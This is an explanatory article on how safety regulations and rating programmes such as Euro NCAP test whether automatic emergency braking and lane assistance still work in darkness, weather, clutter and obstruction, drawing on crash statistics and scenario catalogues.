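# How safety ratings test whether driver assistance systems still perceive the road in degraded conditions

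## Driver assistance systems, their sensors and the conditions that degrade them

A driver assistance system warns the driver, brakes or steers, while the driver remains responsible for driving. It relies on perception software, which detects, classifies and tracks objects in data from cameras, radar and sometimes lidar (a laser scanner). Darkness, glare, rain, fog, dirt, clutter and parked cars reduce what the sensors can detect. Safety rating programmes publish stars or scores so that buyers can compare new cars, and some of their tests measure how well these systems work in such conditions.

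### What the functions do

Forward collision warning monitors the gap to the vehicle ahead and alerts the driver when a crash is near, but does not brake. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes itself. *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a guide from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), distinguishes two forms of AEB. Dynamic brake support adds force when the driver brakes too gently, and crash imminent braking acts when the driver does not brake at all. Pedestrian AEB brakes for people on foot. Buyers may see AEB under a different name in a brochure. Transport Canada's *How this technology works* lists sixteen other names for it, from "active braking" to "smart brake support".

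A second group of functions helps the driver stay in the lane. Lane departure warning alerts a driver who drifts over the markings, lane keeping assistance steers the car gently back, and lane centring steers continuously. Combined steering and speed assistance pairs lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. With this function on, the car can look to a passenger as if it is driving itself.

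*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) rule for systems that combine steering and speed control, leaves responsibility with the driver throughout. The system must check that the driver is still engaged, by hands on the wheel or eyes on the road, and must stop the car if the driver ignores its warnings. According to the regulation's introduction, the better such a system works, the less closely drivers are likely to supervise it. NHTSA describes the driver's role at Levels 0, 1 and 2 of the standard automation scale as "You drive, you monitor". Level 0 covers momentary help such as AEB, Level 1 continuous help with either steering or speed, and Level 2 continuous help with both.

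*Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires new cars and vans to have AEB and an emergency lane-keeping system, which helps when the vehicle is leaving its lane and a collision might be imminent. Both systems must switch back on each time the vehicle starts, and the driver must be able to override them. The rules took effect on 7 July 2024, according to *New EU safety regulations mandate the use of ADAS* (Wood, 2024).

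### From sensor signal to braking

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the path of a moving car. The car's camera delivers a new image many times a second, and its radar delivers a set of echoes, each with a distance and a speed. Software first detects an object by separating a patch of the image, or a cluster of echoes, from the background. It then classifies the object as a pedestrian rather than, for example, a signpost. Next, it tracks the pedestrian by linking detections from successive frames, which gives the pedestrian's speed and direction. Finally, the decision software projects the paths of the car and the pedestrian forward and, if they meet, warns the driver and triggers braking.

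The decision depends largely on time to collision, the seconds left before impact if both parties keep their present speed and path. UN Regulation 152, the international rule for AEB on cars and vans, computes it by dividing the distance ahead by the speed at which the car is closing it. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a consultation draft, reproduces the UN text. For example, a car closing a 20-metre gap at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds.

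The regulation requires a braking demand of at least 5 m/s². At exactly that rate, and ignoring the time the brakes take to build up pressure, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. It must therefore start braking by the time the time to collision falls to 1 second, which leaves 1 of the 2 seconds for detection, classification, tracking and decision. If a parked van hides the pedestrian until the car is 12 metres away, only 0.2 seconds remain. Braking at 9 m/s², which a dry road with good grip permits, stops the car in under 6 metres and increases the 0.2 seconds to about 0.6.

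The driver gets little warning before the system brakes. Regulation 152 requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking when the vehicle is approaching a car ahead too fast for the system to avoid a crash, provided the system can anticipate the collision that early. For a pedestrian or cyclist, the warning may come when braking starts.

### How a camera, a radar and a lidar sense

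A camera's lens directs light onto an image sensor, and a processor turns the sensor's output into a picture. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of how outward-facing sensors fail, rates cameras as the richest source of information for identifying objects. Cameras are also cheap and light. But they do not measure distance, so software has to estimate depth from geometry, and the picture gets worse when the light is poor or the air in front of the lens is not clear.

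Radar transmits radio waves and analyses the echoes to measure the distance, speed and angle of the objects that reflected them. Because it emits its own signal, it works equally well in the dark. Its picture is coarse, however, and depends on what the objects are made of. According to *AD$^2$* (2026), a paper on attacks against driving software, metal strengthens the echo while wood is virtually transparent. Weather can degrade radar, although *AD$^2$* describes its performance as independent of light and weather. Possenti and colleagues cite work in which water and dust on the radar's cover weaken the signal, and other work in which reflective surroundings produce "ghost targets", echoes that place an object where none exists.

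Lidar fires laser pulses and times their return to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. It too works in the dark. But fog, rain and snow scatter the light and make the point cloud sparse and unstable, according to the survey of earlier research in *ObserveDriveBench* (2026), a test of driving models in bad weather. Lidar is still less common than cameras and radar on cars with driver assistance.

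Carmakers combine sensors because each type has different weaknesses. A camera can identify the type of object while radar measures its distance and speed, and radar still works when low sun washes out the camera image. Some of the software that combines the data also gives less weight to a sensor whose data have deteriorated. The benefit in bad weather is less certain than the literature sometimes suggests. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) tested a combined system in simulated weather that degraded the camera and lidar data but left the radar data untouched, partly because no validated model of radar degradation existed. Since the simulation was built on the assumption that radar is robust, its results cannot confirm that it is.

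Combining sensors helps least when one condition affects all of them at once, as when a van stands between the car and a child. It can also mask degradation without identifying which sensor is at fault, as Possenti and colleagues point out.

### Five kinds of degraded sensing

UN Regulation 152 requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) to meet its minimum performance only in favourable conditions, which it lists. The opposites of these conditions make a fair list of those that can degrade AEB.

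The regulation specifies "unobstructed" pedestrians, but on real streets a parked car, a hedge or a queue of traffic may hide the road user for part of the approach. Obstruction differs from every other kind of degraded sensing in that the sensors may be working perfectly, but it leaves the system less time to react, as in the example of the van.

In a cluttered scene, the road user is visible but surrounded by other objects. The regulation excludes several pedestrians crossing at once, and objects so close to the pedestrian that the system cannot clearly separate them. Clutter mainly interferes with detection and classification. A person beside a row of parked cars may merge with them in the image, and reflections from the cars' metal may mask the person's weak radar echo.

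Poor light includes darkness, low sun and the headlamps of other cars. In darkness, the camera receives too little light. Sun and headlamps overexpose part of the image and can hide a pedestrian next to the glare, even though the rest of the scene is bright. Regulation 152 assumes daylight of at least 2,000 lux for pedestrians and cyclists and 1,000 lux for cars, and excludes direct blinding sun.

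The regulation counts conditions such as heavy rain, dense fog and snow as bad weather. These reduce contrast in the camera image and scatter a lidar's pulses. Rain also makes the road slippery, which the regulation treats separately, under the conditions for braking. This distinction matters when interpreting a test result, because a car that hits a dummy on a wet track may have detected it late or taken longer to stop.

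The sensor itself may be dirty, wet, iced over or misaligned. Unlike fog, which the car can drive out of, mud on a lens remains a problem until someone cleans it off. Misalignment is harder to see and can do as much harm. A radar that points one degree to the side misplaces an object 100 metres ahead by about 1.7 metres, roughly half the width of a lane. That is enough to make a stationary car in the vehicle's path appear to be outside it, or one outside the path appear to be in it.

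Possenti and colleagues instead sort faults by root cause into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults. Their classification includes dead pixels and firmware errors, which do not fit the five kinds above. Synergistic faults have causes that interact, such as bad weather and poor light on a rainy night with oncoming headlamps. The review found no systematic catalogue of how simultaneous faults compound one another.

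### Reduced performance, lost availability and false braking

In fog, an automatic emergency braking (AEB) system may keep operating but detect a pedestrian at 15 metres instead of 40, which is a loss of performance. If ice covers the camera and the system switches itself off, it has lost availability. A driver can allow for lost availability if the car reports it, but reduced performance is harder to notice because the dashboard may show no change.

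Under Regulation 171, a combined steering and speed system is "active" while it assists, in "stand-by" when the driver has switched it on but it produces no steering or speed commands, and "off" otherwise. Manufacturers must declare the system's boundaries, considering conditions such as weather and light. When the system detects that it has crossed a boundary, it must go to stand-by and notify the driver at once.

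AEB is less free to switch itself off. Outside the favourable conditions it may fall short of the minimum performance, but Regulation 152 forbids it to deactivate or to unreasonably change its control strategy. It must light a failure warning when it detects that a sensor is blind or misaligned. Because the warning depends on that detection, a system that has lost most of its range without detecting the loss gives the driver neither the braking nor the warning.

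Perception errors can also make a car brake hard for something that poses no threat, such as a metal sign or a ghost echo, and the traffic behind may then hit it. Designers choose how much evidence of a collision the software needs before it brakes. If it needs less, the car misses fewer pedestrians but brakes falsely more often. Degraded sensing makes this tradeoff harder because it weakens the evidence for real objects and can add evidence for objects that aren't there.

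Drivers complain about false braking. At a UN working party in September 2025, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), the French representative said that the national market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports. Without the number of cars on the road, these reports do not give a rate. He also raised a fatal crash in Paris. The carmakers' international association, OICA, doubted that the braking rules were the main cause of a crash at 140 km/h in a city, and added that pressing the accelerator suppresses unwanted braking. At the following session, also recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, OICA cautioned that wider test protocols could increase false positives. Carmakers have an interest in narrower tests, but the reasoning is sound, because a programme that scored only collisions with dummies would reward a car that brakes too readily.

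### Ratings and regulations

A car must meet regulatory minimums before its maker may sell it, and those in Regulation 152 are modest. A car with only its driver aboard must avoid a pedestrian at speeds up to 42 km/h, and a more heavily loaded car must do so up to 40 km/h. At 60 km/h, either car may still hit the pedestrian at 35 km/h. These requirements apply in daylight, on a dry road, with nobody else crossing.

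A consumer rating rewards performance above the minimum but cannot keep a car off the market, so its influence depends on buyers and on manufacturers wanting a good score. Euro NCAP (2025), the European programme, announced that from 2026 it would score cars out of 100 in each of four stages of safety, including crash avoidance, and that thresholds in every stage would determine the stars. It revises its criteria every three years. The 2026 revision adds scenarios meant to make crash avoidance more robust in realistic conditions. After criticism of annoying warnings and intrusive interventions, Euro NCAP also assesses assistance systems during real-world driving. The other main programmes are the US government's New Car Assessment Program, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, ANCAP in Australia and New Zealand, JNCAP in Japan, KNCAP in South Korea and C-NCAP in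 China.

Safety ratings are voluntary, so they cannot guarantee anything about cars whose makers ignore them. In *Euro NCAP* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, welcomes the new protocols but insists that voluntary ratings do not replace legislation. It urges the European Commission to use the protocols as a blueprint for its next revision of the law.

Rating test results can also delay regulation. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release of 24 November 2026, reports that AEB is standard on almost all light vehicles in the United States, but that systems in model-year 2025 vehicles struggled in preliminary rating tests to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency therefore proposed giving major manufacturers until September 2031, instead of September 2029,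 to meet a stricter AEB standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA* (2026), a new working group must also revise the UN's AEB rule, Regulation 152, by September 2028, and its remit includes pedestrians at night and false activation.

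## Finding the conditions that matter in crash records

A rating programme cannot test every combination of speed, light, weather and street layout, and crash records help it choose which ones to test. Comparing cars with and without a system shows how many crashes the system prevents in each condition. Studying individual crashes shows what surrounded the road user and what hid them from the car.

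### Rear-end crashes by light and weather

The largest analyses of the first kind come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool data and the non-profit MITRE Corporation analyzes it. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) used vehicle identification numbers to match equipment lists that nine manufacturers supplied for 98 million cars with 21.2 million crashes that police in 16 US states reported between 2016 and 2023. This yielded 7.7 million crashed cars whose equipment was known.

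Nobody records the crashes that a system prevents, so PARTS infers them. A car with AEB should run into the car ahead less often, but the system does little to stop another driver from running into it from behind. The number of times that cars are struck from behind therefore serves as a rough measure of how much people drive them. This method is called quasi-induced exposure, and its formula is:

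effectiveness = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, cars with AEB) ÷ (striking ÷ struck, cars without AEB)

In the PARTS data, cars with AEB struck the car ahead 115,248 times and were themselves struck 364,432 times, a ratio of 0.316. For cars without AEB, the counts were 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.756. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 0.42, a 58% reduction in these crashes before adjustment. This overstates AEB's apparent effect because cars with AEB are newer, and newer cars crash less for other reasons too. After adjusting for model year, driver, road and weather, PARTS estimated a 49% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50%. The reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023.

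PARTS also found that AEB prevented a smaller share of rear-end crashes in the dark, in bad weather and on roads that were not dry. Bad weather and roads that are not dry occur together so often that the study could not separate their effects.

PARTS's follow-up, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), found the same pattern for crashes with at least a moderate injury, which AEB cut by 55%. AEB cut fatal and serious crashes by 42%. The estimated reductions for these crashes were also smaller in the dark than in daylight, but this group included only 1,064 cars with AEB, and the study's formal test did not confirm that light made a difference.

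The newest study, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), lists how many striking and struck cars had AEB in each condition. PARTS did not convert these counts into effectiveness, but the last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula above to them. These estimates are not adjusted for the age of the car or anything else, so they are too high, as with the 58% above, and the differences between rows are more informative.

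| Condition | Striking cars | Share of striking cars with AEB | Share of struck cars with AEB | Unadjusted reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 393,199 | 20.5% | 38.2% | 58% |
| Dark, lit road | 66,043 | 22.8% | 37.3% | 50% |
| Dark, unlit road | 14,964 | 21.0% | 34.1% | 49% |
| Clear weather | 380,311 | 20.9% | 38.4% | 58% |
| Rain | 35,931 | 21.6% | 36.6% | 52% |
| Fog or smoke | 1,138 | 19.9% | 33.0% | 50% |
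| Falling snow or ice | 5,534 | 26.7% | 34.0% | 29% |
| Snow or slush on the road | 4,710 | 27.7% | 33.8% | 25% |

Snow stands out, but it is poor evidence about sensors because it also makes the road slippery. PARTS lists both reduced traction and sensor limits as possible reasons, and adds that AEB may be more or less common in snowy regions. Comparing struck cars in the same condition should remove only part of that problem.

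Darkness is more useful to a tester because it doesn't change tyre grip. The loss of eight or nine percentage points is modest, and some of it may come from the drivers, since night drivers may be faster, more tired or more often drunk. Still, the adjusted analysis from January 2025 also suggests a loss in darkness.

Fog would be a good test of the sensors because it does not make a road slippery as snow does. But the sample is small enough that, from chance alone, the true value behind the 50% could be anywhere from about 40% to 58%, and the upper end of that range matches the figure for clear weather.

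The January 2025 PARTS study also gives some reason to trust track tests. It found that AEB prevented fewer crashes on models that had failed the US rating programme's criteria for dynamic brake support than on cars with AEB overall.

### Why pedestrian crashes are harder to split

In the crash data, pedestrian AEB reduces crashes far less than AEB for cars ahead does. In the January 2025 study, it reduced frontal crashes with people outside cars by 9%, with an interval of 3% to 14%. These people included cyclists and scooter riders, whom some systems may not have been built to detect. The adjustments change this estimate even more than the one for rear-end crashes, since the raw counts give a reduction of 26%.

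Earlier work suggested that the benefit of pedestrian automatic emergency braking depended on how well lit the road was. A 2022 study of more than 1,500 crashes by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, found pedestrian crash rates 27% lower for cars with the system (Automotive Fleet, *Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Systems Fail to Reduce Crashes After Dark*, 2022). At night on roads without street lighting, the system made no difference to the odds of a crash (Streetsblog USA, *Ped. Automatic Braking Doesn't Work Well on Dark Streets*, 2022). IIHS researchers Kidd and Spivey still relied on the study when introducing their own experiments with lighting and clothing in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (2024). They summarise it more broadly, as showing a benefit by day but none at night.

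The PARTS studies cover many more pedestrian crashes, about 17,000 in the January 2025 study, but they neither confirm nor refute the finding about unlit roads. None of the conditions they examined, including light and weather, changed the measured effect of pedestrian AEB. In the raw counts from the August 2026 study, the reduction was larger in the dark (33% on lit roads and 29% on unlit ones) than in daylight (25%). This is only weak evidence against the finding, because the counts are also unadjusted and the study's test found no significant effect of light.

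PARTS estimated that it would have needed about 10,900 pedestrian crashes with complete records to detect an effect of light, and about 35,600 to detect an effect of weather. The study had 7,447. Of these, 42 happened in fog or smoke, 38 in falling snow or ice, and 10 on an icy road. Only about 10 of the 42 crashes in fog or smoke involved a car with the system, which is too few to estimate the effect of fog reliably.

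Carey's *Nighttime Safety Improved with Pedestrian Detection* reports that cars in American Automobile Association track tests avoided 60% of night-time pedestrian impacts in 2025, up from 0% in 2019. The PARTS crash records end in September 2023, so they provide little evidence about the newest systems. For now, the case for testing pedestrian AEB in the dark rests on the older IIHS finding, track results and the number of people who die at night, rather than on a current measurement of how much less effective the systems are in the dark.

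### How VERDAS analysed pedestrian crashes

The American studies identify conditions in which AEB may be less effective, but a police code such as "dark, lighted" doesn't describe a scene in enough detail to recreate it on a test track. A Swedish project called VERDAS aimed to develop scenarios that could be tested. The test track AstaZero coordinated the project, which ran from May 2024 to August 2025 with SEK 3.4 million from Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency. According to the project members' description in Vinnova's *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance (VERDAS)*, Euro NCAP included the proposed scenarios in its 2026 protocol.

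*From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, by Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, describes the analysis, which started with general statistics and narrowed to single crashes. The team included Volvo Cars and Toyota, whose cars Euro NCAP rates, along with two insurers and Viscando, a company that measures traffic.

The team first looked for the most common type of conflict between cars and pedestrians. It used three sources: GIDAS, an in-depth German study of injury crashes; PAV, a database of claims made to the Swedish insurer If; and data from the Swedish Transport Administration, which cover only deaths. The most common type in all three was the straight crossing path, in which a car drives straight on and a pedestrian walks straight across in front of it. It accounted for 52–69% of car-to-pedestrian crashes and 63–82% of deaths.

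The upper ends of both ranges come from the raw German data, which overrepresent crossing crashes. Weighting the German sample to make it representative lowers their share to 52% of crashes, almost the same as the 53% in the Swedish claims. The corresponding shares of deaths are 63% and 68%, and the Swedish database of deaths gives 71%. About half of all crashes and about two thirds of deaths is therefore a fairer summary than the full ranges. The correction doesn't undermine the choice of conflict, since no other pattern exceeds 17% of crashes in any of the databases. Reversing cars, for example, cause about a sixth of crashes but far fewer deaths.

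The share of crossing crashes that happened at night, dusk or dawn was 28% in the German data, 42% in the Swedish claims and 57% in the Swedish data on deaths. Some of this difference reflects severity, because the third source covers only deaths. Sweden's dark winters may also contribute. The light was unknown in 11% of the Swedish claims. A programme would give darkness top priority if it used the Swedish deaths, but would treat it as secondary if it used only the German injury crashes.

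The databases differ less on obstruction. Something hid the pedestrian in 41% of the German crashes and in 37% of the Swedish claims for which the pedestrian's direction was known. The shares rise to 43% and 48% when cases with no record of whether there was an obstruction are excluded. The Swedish database of deaths has no figures on obstruction. The databases differ sharply again on where people crossed, as 23% of the German crashes happened at a designated crossing, compared with 61% of the Swedish claims.

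The team then examined 471 computer reconstructions of German crossing crashes. One second before impact, the average car was going 37 km/h when the pedestrian came from the right and 43 km/h when from the left. Pedestrians moved at about 7 km/h, a fast walk. Drivers barely braked, with peak deceleration averaging less than 2 m/s². This is well below the 5 m/s² that UN Regulation 152 requires of AEB, so earlier detection could have helped a good deal.

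To see how people cross when nothing goes wrong, which crash reconstructions do not show, the team used Viscando's measurements at two crossings, one in Viken in Norway and one in Stockholm. The measurements cover about 88,000 cars and 11,000 pedestrians in total. Cars near the crossings averaged 24 km/h in Viken, where the limit is 50 km/h, and 16 km/h in Stockholm, where it is 30 km/h. These averages are far below the speeds in the German crashes, presumably because the measurements include every car, not only those in critical situations.

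In Stockholm, pedestrians slowed down as they approached the road and sped up just before stepping onto it, unlike the dummy in a typical test. In Viken, many took a short cut and entered the road at an angle, some well outside the painted crossing. Software that learns to predict people walking straight across at constant speed may predict these movements badly. But observations from two crossings cannot establish how common this behaviour is elsewhere.

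Finally, the researchers went through 140 crossing crashes one by one, looking for anything that might interfere with detection or tracking, such as poles, bins, bollards, parked cars, other pedestrians and low sun. Some German cases came with photographs and reconstructed paths. For the Swedish insurance cases, the team measured the distance from the point of impact to nearby objects. The most direct evidence came from 33 crashes in which Volvo cars had stored images from the driver assistance camera just before impact.

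Adding up the six groups of cases in the paper gives these totals:

- Fixed objects or other clutter were present in 124 of the 140 crashes. In 99 there was more than one post on the side from which the pedestrian came. Bins and electrical cabinets appeared in 18, and bollards in 13.
- Other pedestrians or cyclists were within seven metres in 16 crashes.
- Something partly or fully hid the pedestrian in 67 crashes. Moving or temporarily stopped vehicles did so in 32 of them, parked vehicles in 12, signposts and fences in 10, buildings in 7 and vegetation in 6.

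The figures on what hid the pedestrian are probably the most useful to a test designer. Euro NCAP's earlier protocol already had a child step out from behind parked cars, but moving or stopped traffic hid the pedestrian almost three times as often as parked cars did. Petersson and colleagues add that existing protocols don't include pedestrians who emerge between vehicles, or from behind vehicles on the opposite side of the road.

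Few of the crashes happened with almost no clutter, and those resembled the existing track tests. From the rest, the team developed proposals that each add one element to an existing test, such as a row of four bollards in front of the pedestrian's path, which makes it possible to measure that element's effect. The team later tried such additions on the track.

The analysis is strongest on clutter and obstruction. The researchers' checklist included low sun, but the published summary of the cases gives no count for it. The paper also gives no figures for rain, fog or dirty sensors, and it leaves weather to later work. VERDAS did not compare bad weather with bollards, so it gives no reason to rank bad weather lower.

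### Why a crash share is not a risk

Posts stood near the pedestrian in most of the 140 crashes, but this does not show that posts make crashes more likely, because they stand beside most urban crossings. They would appear in most crash photographs even if they had no effect on the sensors. To estimate their effect, the team would have needed a comparison group, such as similar crossings where cars with the same systems braked in time. The crash databases do not include those cases.

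The same problem affects light and weather. A condition's share of crashes measures risk only when divided by its share of exposure, meaning how much driving, or how many encounters with pedestrians, takes place in that condition. In the August 2026 data, 42 of the 7,447 pedestrian crashes, or 0.56%, happened in fog or smoke. If, for example, 0.2% of driving takes place in those conditions, the risk per kilometre is 0.56 ÷ 0.2 = 2.8 times the average. If the true figure is 1%, the risk is 0.56 ÷ 1 = 0.56 times the average, and fog looks safer than ordinary weather. The crash count is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether fog is dangerous without the exposure figure.

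Exposure is hard to measure for night and fog. Odometers record distance but not light, and a weather station may miss fog a few kilometres away. For pedestrian crashes, a tester would also need to know how many people were walking. According to NHTSA figures in Streetsblog (2022), 34% of US pedestrian deaths between 2015 and 2019 happened on unlit roads at night. That figure doesn't measure the risk to each pedestrian, which must be very high if few people walk on such roads at night.

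A tester can still use a condition's share of crashes to decide where an improvement would save the most people. In the Swedish data, 57% of fatal crossing crashes happened at night, dusk or dawn. If better sensing prevented a tenth of those, total deaths in crossing crashes would fall by 5.7%, however much people drive at those times. The same improvement in fog would save very few people, even if fog were extremely dangerous for each driver in it. A programme with limited track time therefore has a sound reason to test darkness before fog.

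Quasi-induced exposure avoids part of the problem by comparing cars with and without the system in the same condition, so that the amount of driving in fog cancels out. This works only if being struck from behind measures exposure equally well for both groups of cars. PARTS reports that separate research using actual mileage supports using these crashes as the measure. The assumption is less secure for pedestrian crashes, because being struck from behind depends on other cars and not on the number of pedestrians. If the newer cars with pedestrian AEB are driven more on motorways, the system will seem to prevent crashes that those cars were unlikely to have anyway.

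### What the records leave out

The PARTS data show whether a car left the factory with a system, but not whether the driver had switched it off or whether it acted before the crash. This particularly affects the lane functions, because drivers use them less than AEB. Cars that combine lane warnings, lane keeping and lane centring had only 4% fewer single-car road departures, perhaps partly because the systems were off. The January 2025 study found no change in the lane functions' effect with light or weather, but it had no information on whether the road had visible lane markings.

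The records also omit the type of sensor, so PARTS could not compare cars that rely on a camera alone with those that add radar. That comparison would best show whether radar helps in darkness and rain. The partners also report results only for groups of manufacturers, so readers cannot learn which manufacturers' systems work in darkness.

Police reports seldom give the car's actual speed or describe what the driver could see, and states code light and weather differently. A code such as "rain" covers both a drizzle and a cloudburst. None of the databases in these studies records mud on a camera or ice on a radar cover at the moment of impact, so a crash caused by dirt blocking the camera looks the same as one in which a clean camera failed to detect the pedestrian.

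Better-documented crash data usually cover fewer cases. Petersson and colleagues chose the 140 crashes for variety and detail, not at random. Most came from Germany and Sweden, although the 33 Volvo crashes with camera images include some from other countries. The team therefore insists that any new test should rest on representative statistics as well as striking individual cases. Obstruction meets that standard in both Germany and Sweden. The case for individual objects, such as bollards or signposts of a particular width, still depends mostly on the hand-picked crashes.

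## What scenario catalogues contain

Crash records show which conflicts matter, but before a laboratory can test "a pedestrian crossing in poor light", someone must decide how fast the car goes, where the dummy starts and how dark it is. Scenario catalogues organise these decisions. Each entry starts with a type of conflict, such as a car driving straight on while a pedestrian crosses from the kerb. It then lists parameters, each with a range of values, and conditions such as darkness or parked cars, which a tester can add without changing the conflict.

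### From a conflict to a concrete test

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026) sorts scenarios into three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the conflict in words. A logical scenario adds parameters and their ranges. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter, so a laboratory or simulator can run it.

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) includes a scenario that illustrates all three levels. At the functional level, a car drives forward and an adult walks into its path from the near (kerb) side. At the logical level, the car travels at 10 to 60 km/h in steps of 10, the pedestrian walks at 5 km/h, and the test is run by day or at night. The last parameter is the impact position, the point on the car's front that would hit the pedestrian if the car did not brake. It has five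 values between 10% and 90% of the car's width, measured from the near side.

In a night test at 40 km/h with an impact position of 25%, the car covers 11.1 metres per second and the dummy 1.39. Two seconds before the planned impact, the car must be 22.2 metres from the meeting point and the dummy 2.8 metres. On a car 1.8 metres wide, the 25% position is 0.45 metres in from the edge. Ignoring its own width, the dummy is in the car's path for only 0.45 ÷ 1.39 = 0.32 seconds before the impact. At the 75% position, it would be there for 0.97 seconds. A system that brakes only once the pedestrian is in the car's path therefore has three times as long to respond at the 75% position.

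The protocol also allows the car to exceed its target speed by at most 1 km/h and the dummy's speed to vary by 0.2 km/h, and both must stay within 5 centimetres of their lines. The track must be dry, with no rain or snow falling and visibility above 1 kilometre. Apart from lighting columns at night, nothing that could disturb the sensors may stand within 5 metres of the car's path, and the background must be plain. Daytime tests need more than 2,000 lux, and the car may not drive towards direct sun. These rules help different laboratories get the same result, but they also remove every kind of degraded sensing from this scenario except darkness, so a catalogue has to add the others back as extra conditions.

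### Euro NCAP's Mega Matrix

Euro NCAP's working group on crash avoidance drew up a list of degraded conditions for the 2026 rating. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, includes the working draft of this list, called the "Crash Avoidance Mega Matrix". Test laboratories, carmakers and technical experts spent three years on the project. They chose variations that contribute to real crashes, challenge current systems and can be repeated in a laboratory.

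The draft has 35 rows, one for each conflict or group of similar conflicts. Of these, 21 cover frontal collisions, 6 cover lane departures and 8 cover low-speed manoeuvres. The 14 columns describe the test car (speed, sideways speed, impact position and the driver's actions), the target (type, speed, acceleration, starting position, direction and appearance) and the surroundings (weather and dirt, illumination, clutter and obstruction). Euro NCAP calls a controlled variation of this sort a robustness layer. The table lists the main entries for the crossing adult and shows how the July 2026 protocol treats them. "Field data" means evidence that the manufacturer gathers on real roads.

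| Column | Working draft | 2026 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Car speed | 10–60 km/h | Track tests of sampled values |
| Impact position | 10–90% of the car's width | Track tests of sampled values |
| Pedestrian speed | 5 km/h, varied up to 8 km/h | 3 or 8 km/h as a variation, on the track |
| Walking direction | Up to 20° either way from straight across | 10° one way or 20° the other, on the track |
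| Type of pedestrian | Child | Field data |
| Appearance | Reflective or dark clothing | Field data |
| Weather and dirt | A tick for rain, fog, dirt, ice and moisture | Field data |
| Low sun | Listed | Field data |
| Headlamp glare at night | Listed | Field data; track test on request |
| Clutter | Traffic sign, refuge or bin | Field data; track test on request |
| Obstruction | Person standing 1–1.5 m from the one crossing | Does not apply to this scenario |

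The draft is much more precise about movement than about weather. It gives speeds in km/h and directions in degrees, but uses a single tick for rain, fog, dirt, ice and moisture together. It doesn't specify the rainfall per hour, the visibility in fog or how much of the lens the mud should cover. The Mega Matrix therefore describes movement in logical scenarios but weather only at the functional level.

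Some entries disappeared between the draft and the protocol. The draft included a pedestrian who walks along the road towards the car, but the protocol includes only one walking in the same direction as the car. The draft applied headlamp glare to crossing cyclists and to cars and motorcycles ahead, whereas the protocol applies it only to pedestrians. The protocol's test conditions also omit the guard rail that the draft placed beside the car ahead. In the draft's low-speed rows, the columns for the surroundings contain only one entry, a range of rear gaps in the test where a car door opens into a cyclist's path. Palao and colleagues expect scenery and poor light to affect low-speed systems too, but report that Euro NCAP postponed the variations to 2029.

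Most of the remaining conditions that affect perception are not routinely tested on a track. Euro NCAP's secretariat can request a track test in darkness, headlamp glare, clutter or obstruction, and *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (Euro NCAP, 2026) sets out the arrangements for all of these except darkness. The protocol does not provide for track tests in rain, fog or low sun, or with a dirty sensor. Palao and colleagues explain this division by what a laboratory can keep the same for every car, which includes the position of a parked van but not that of the sun.

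### Catalogues that start from the sensor

Euro NCAP's group started from conflicts and looked for realistic ways to vary them. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) instead starts by dividing driving into perception, decision and operation, then lists what can disturb each. A perception disturbance is anything that stops the sensors from detecting or recognising the surroundings correctly, whether the cause lies in the car, the environment or the object being sensed.

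JAMA sets out a large matrix for radar, lidar and cameras. The rows are causes, such as mud on the sensor or a wet road, and the columns are the physical ways perception fails, such as a weakened signal, an unwanted reflection or an overexposed image. Each cell grades the effect as small, medium or great. The table below gives the highest grade for some of the causes most relevant to a driver assistance system.

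| Cause | Radar | Lidar | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain in the air | Medium | Great | Great |
| Dense fog | Small | Great | Great |
| Water on the sensor's surface | Great | Great | Great |
| Mud or dirt on the sensor's surface | Medium | Great | Great |
| Direct sunlight | None | Great | Medium |

These grades are useful for choosing tests, although they are not measurements and the lidar matrix does not separate light rain from heavy. According to the grades, water on a radar's cover does more harm than heavy rain in the air, and dense fog does very little. A tester with limited time to challenge a radar should therefore wet the front of the car and save fog tests for cars that rely on a camera.

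JAMA also explains how to set limits using the law or weather statistics. In its fog example, roads close when visibility falls below 50 metres, so systems don't have to handle thicker fog. The Mega Matrix gives only a tick, without a number of this kind. However, a limit based on road closures suits a motorway better than a village street.

The Japanese work also has an international counterpart, ISO 34502. Japan formulated the standard, according to METI's *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022), a release from Japan's industry ministry. ISO (2022) published the first edition in November 2022, and it is still current. The standard covers automated driving on limited-access highways, and a summary of it lists among its uses the search for critical scenarios that challenge perception, decision-making and control.

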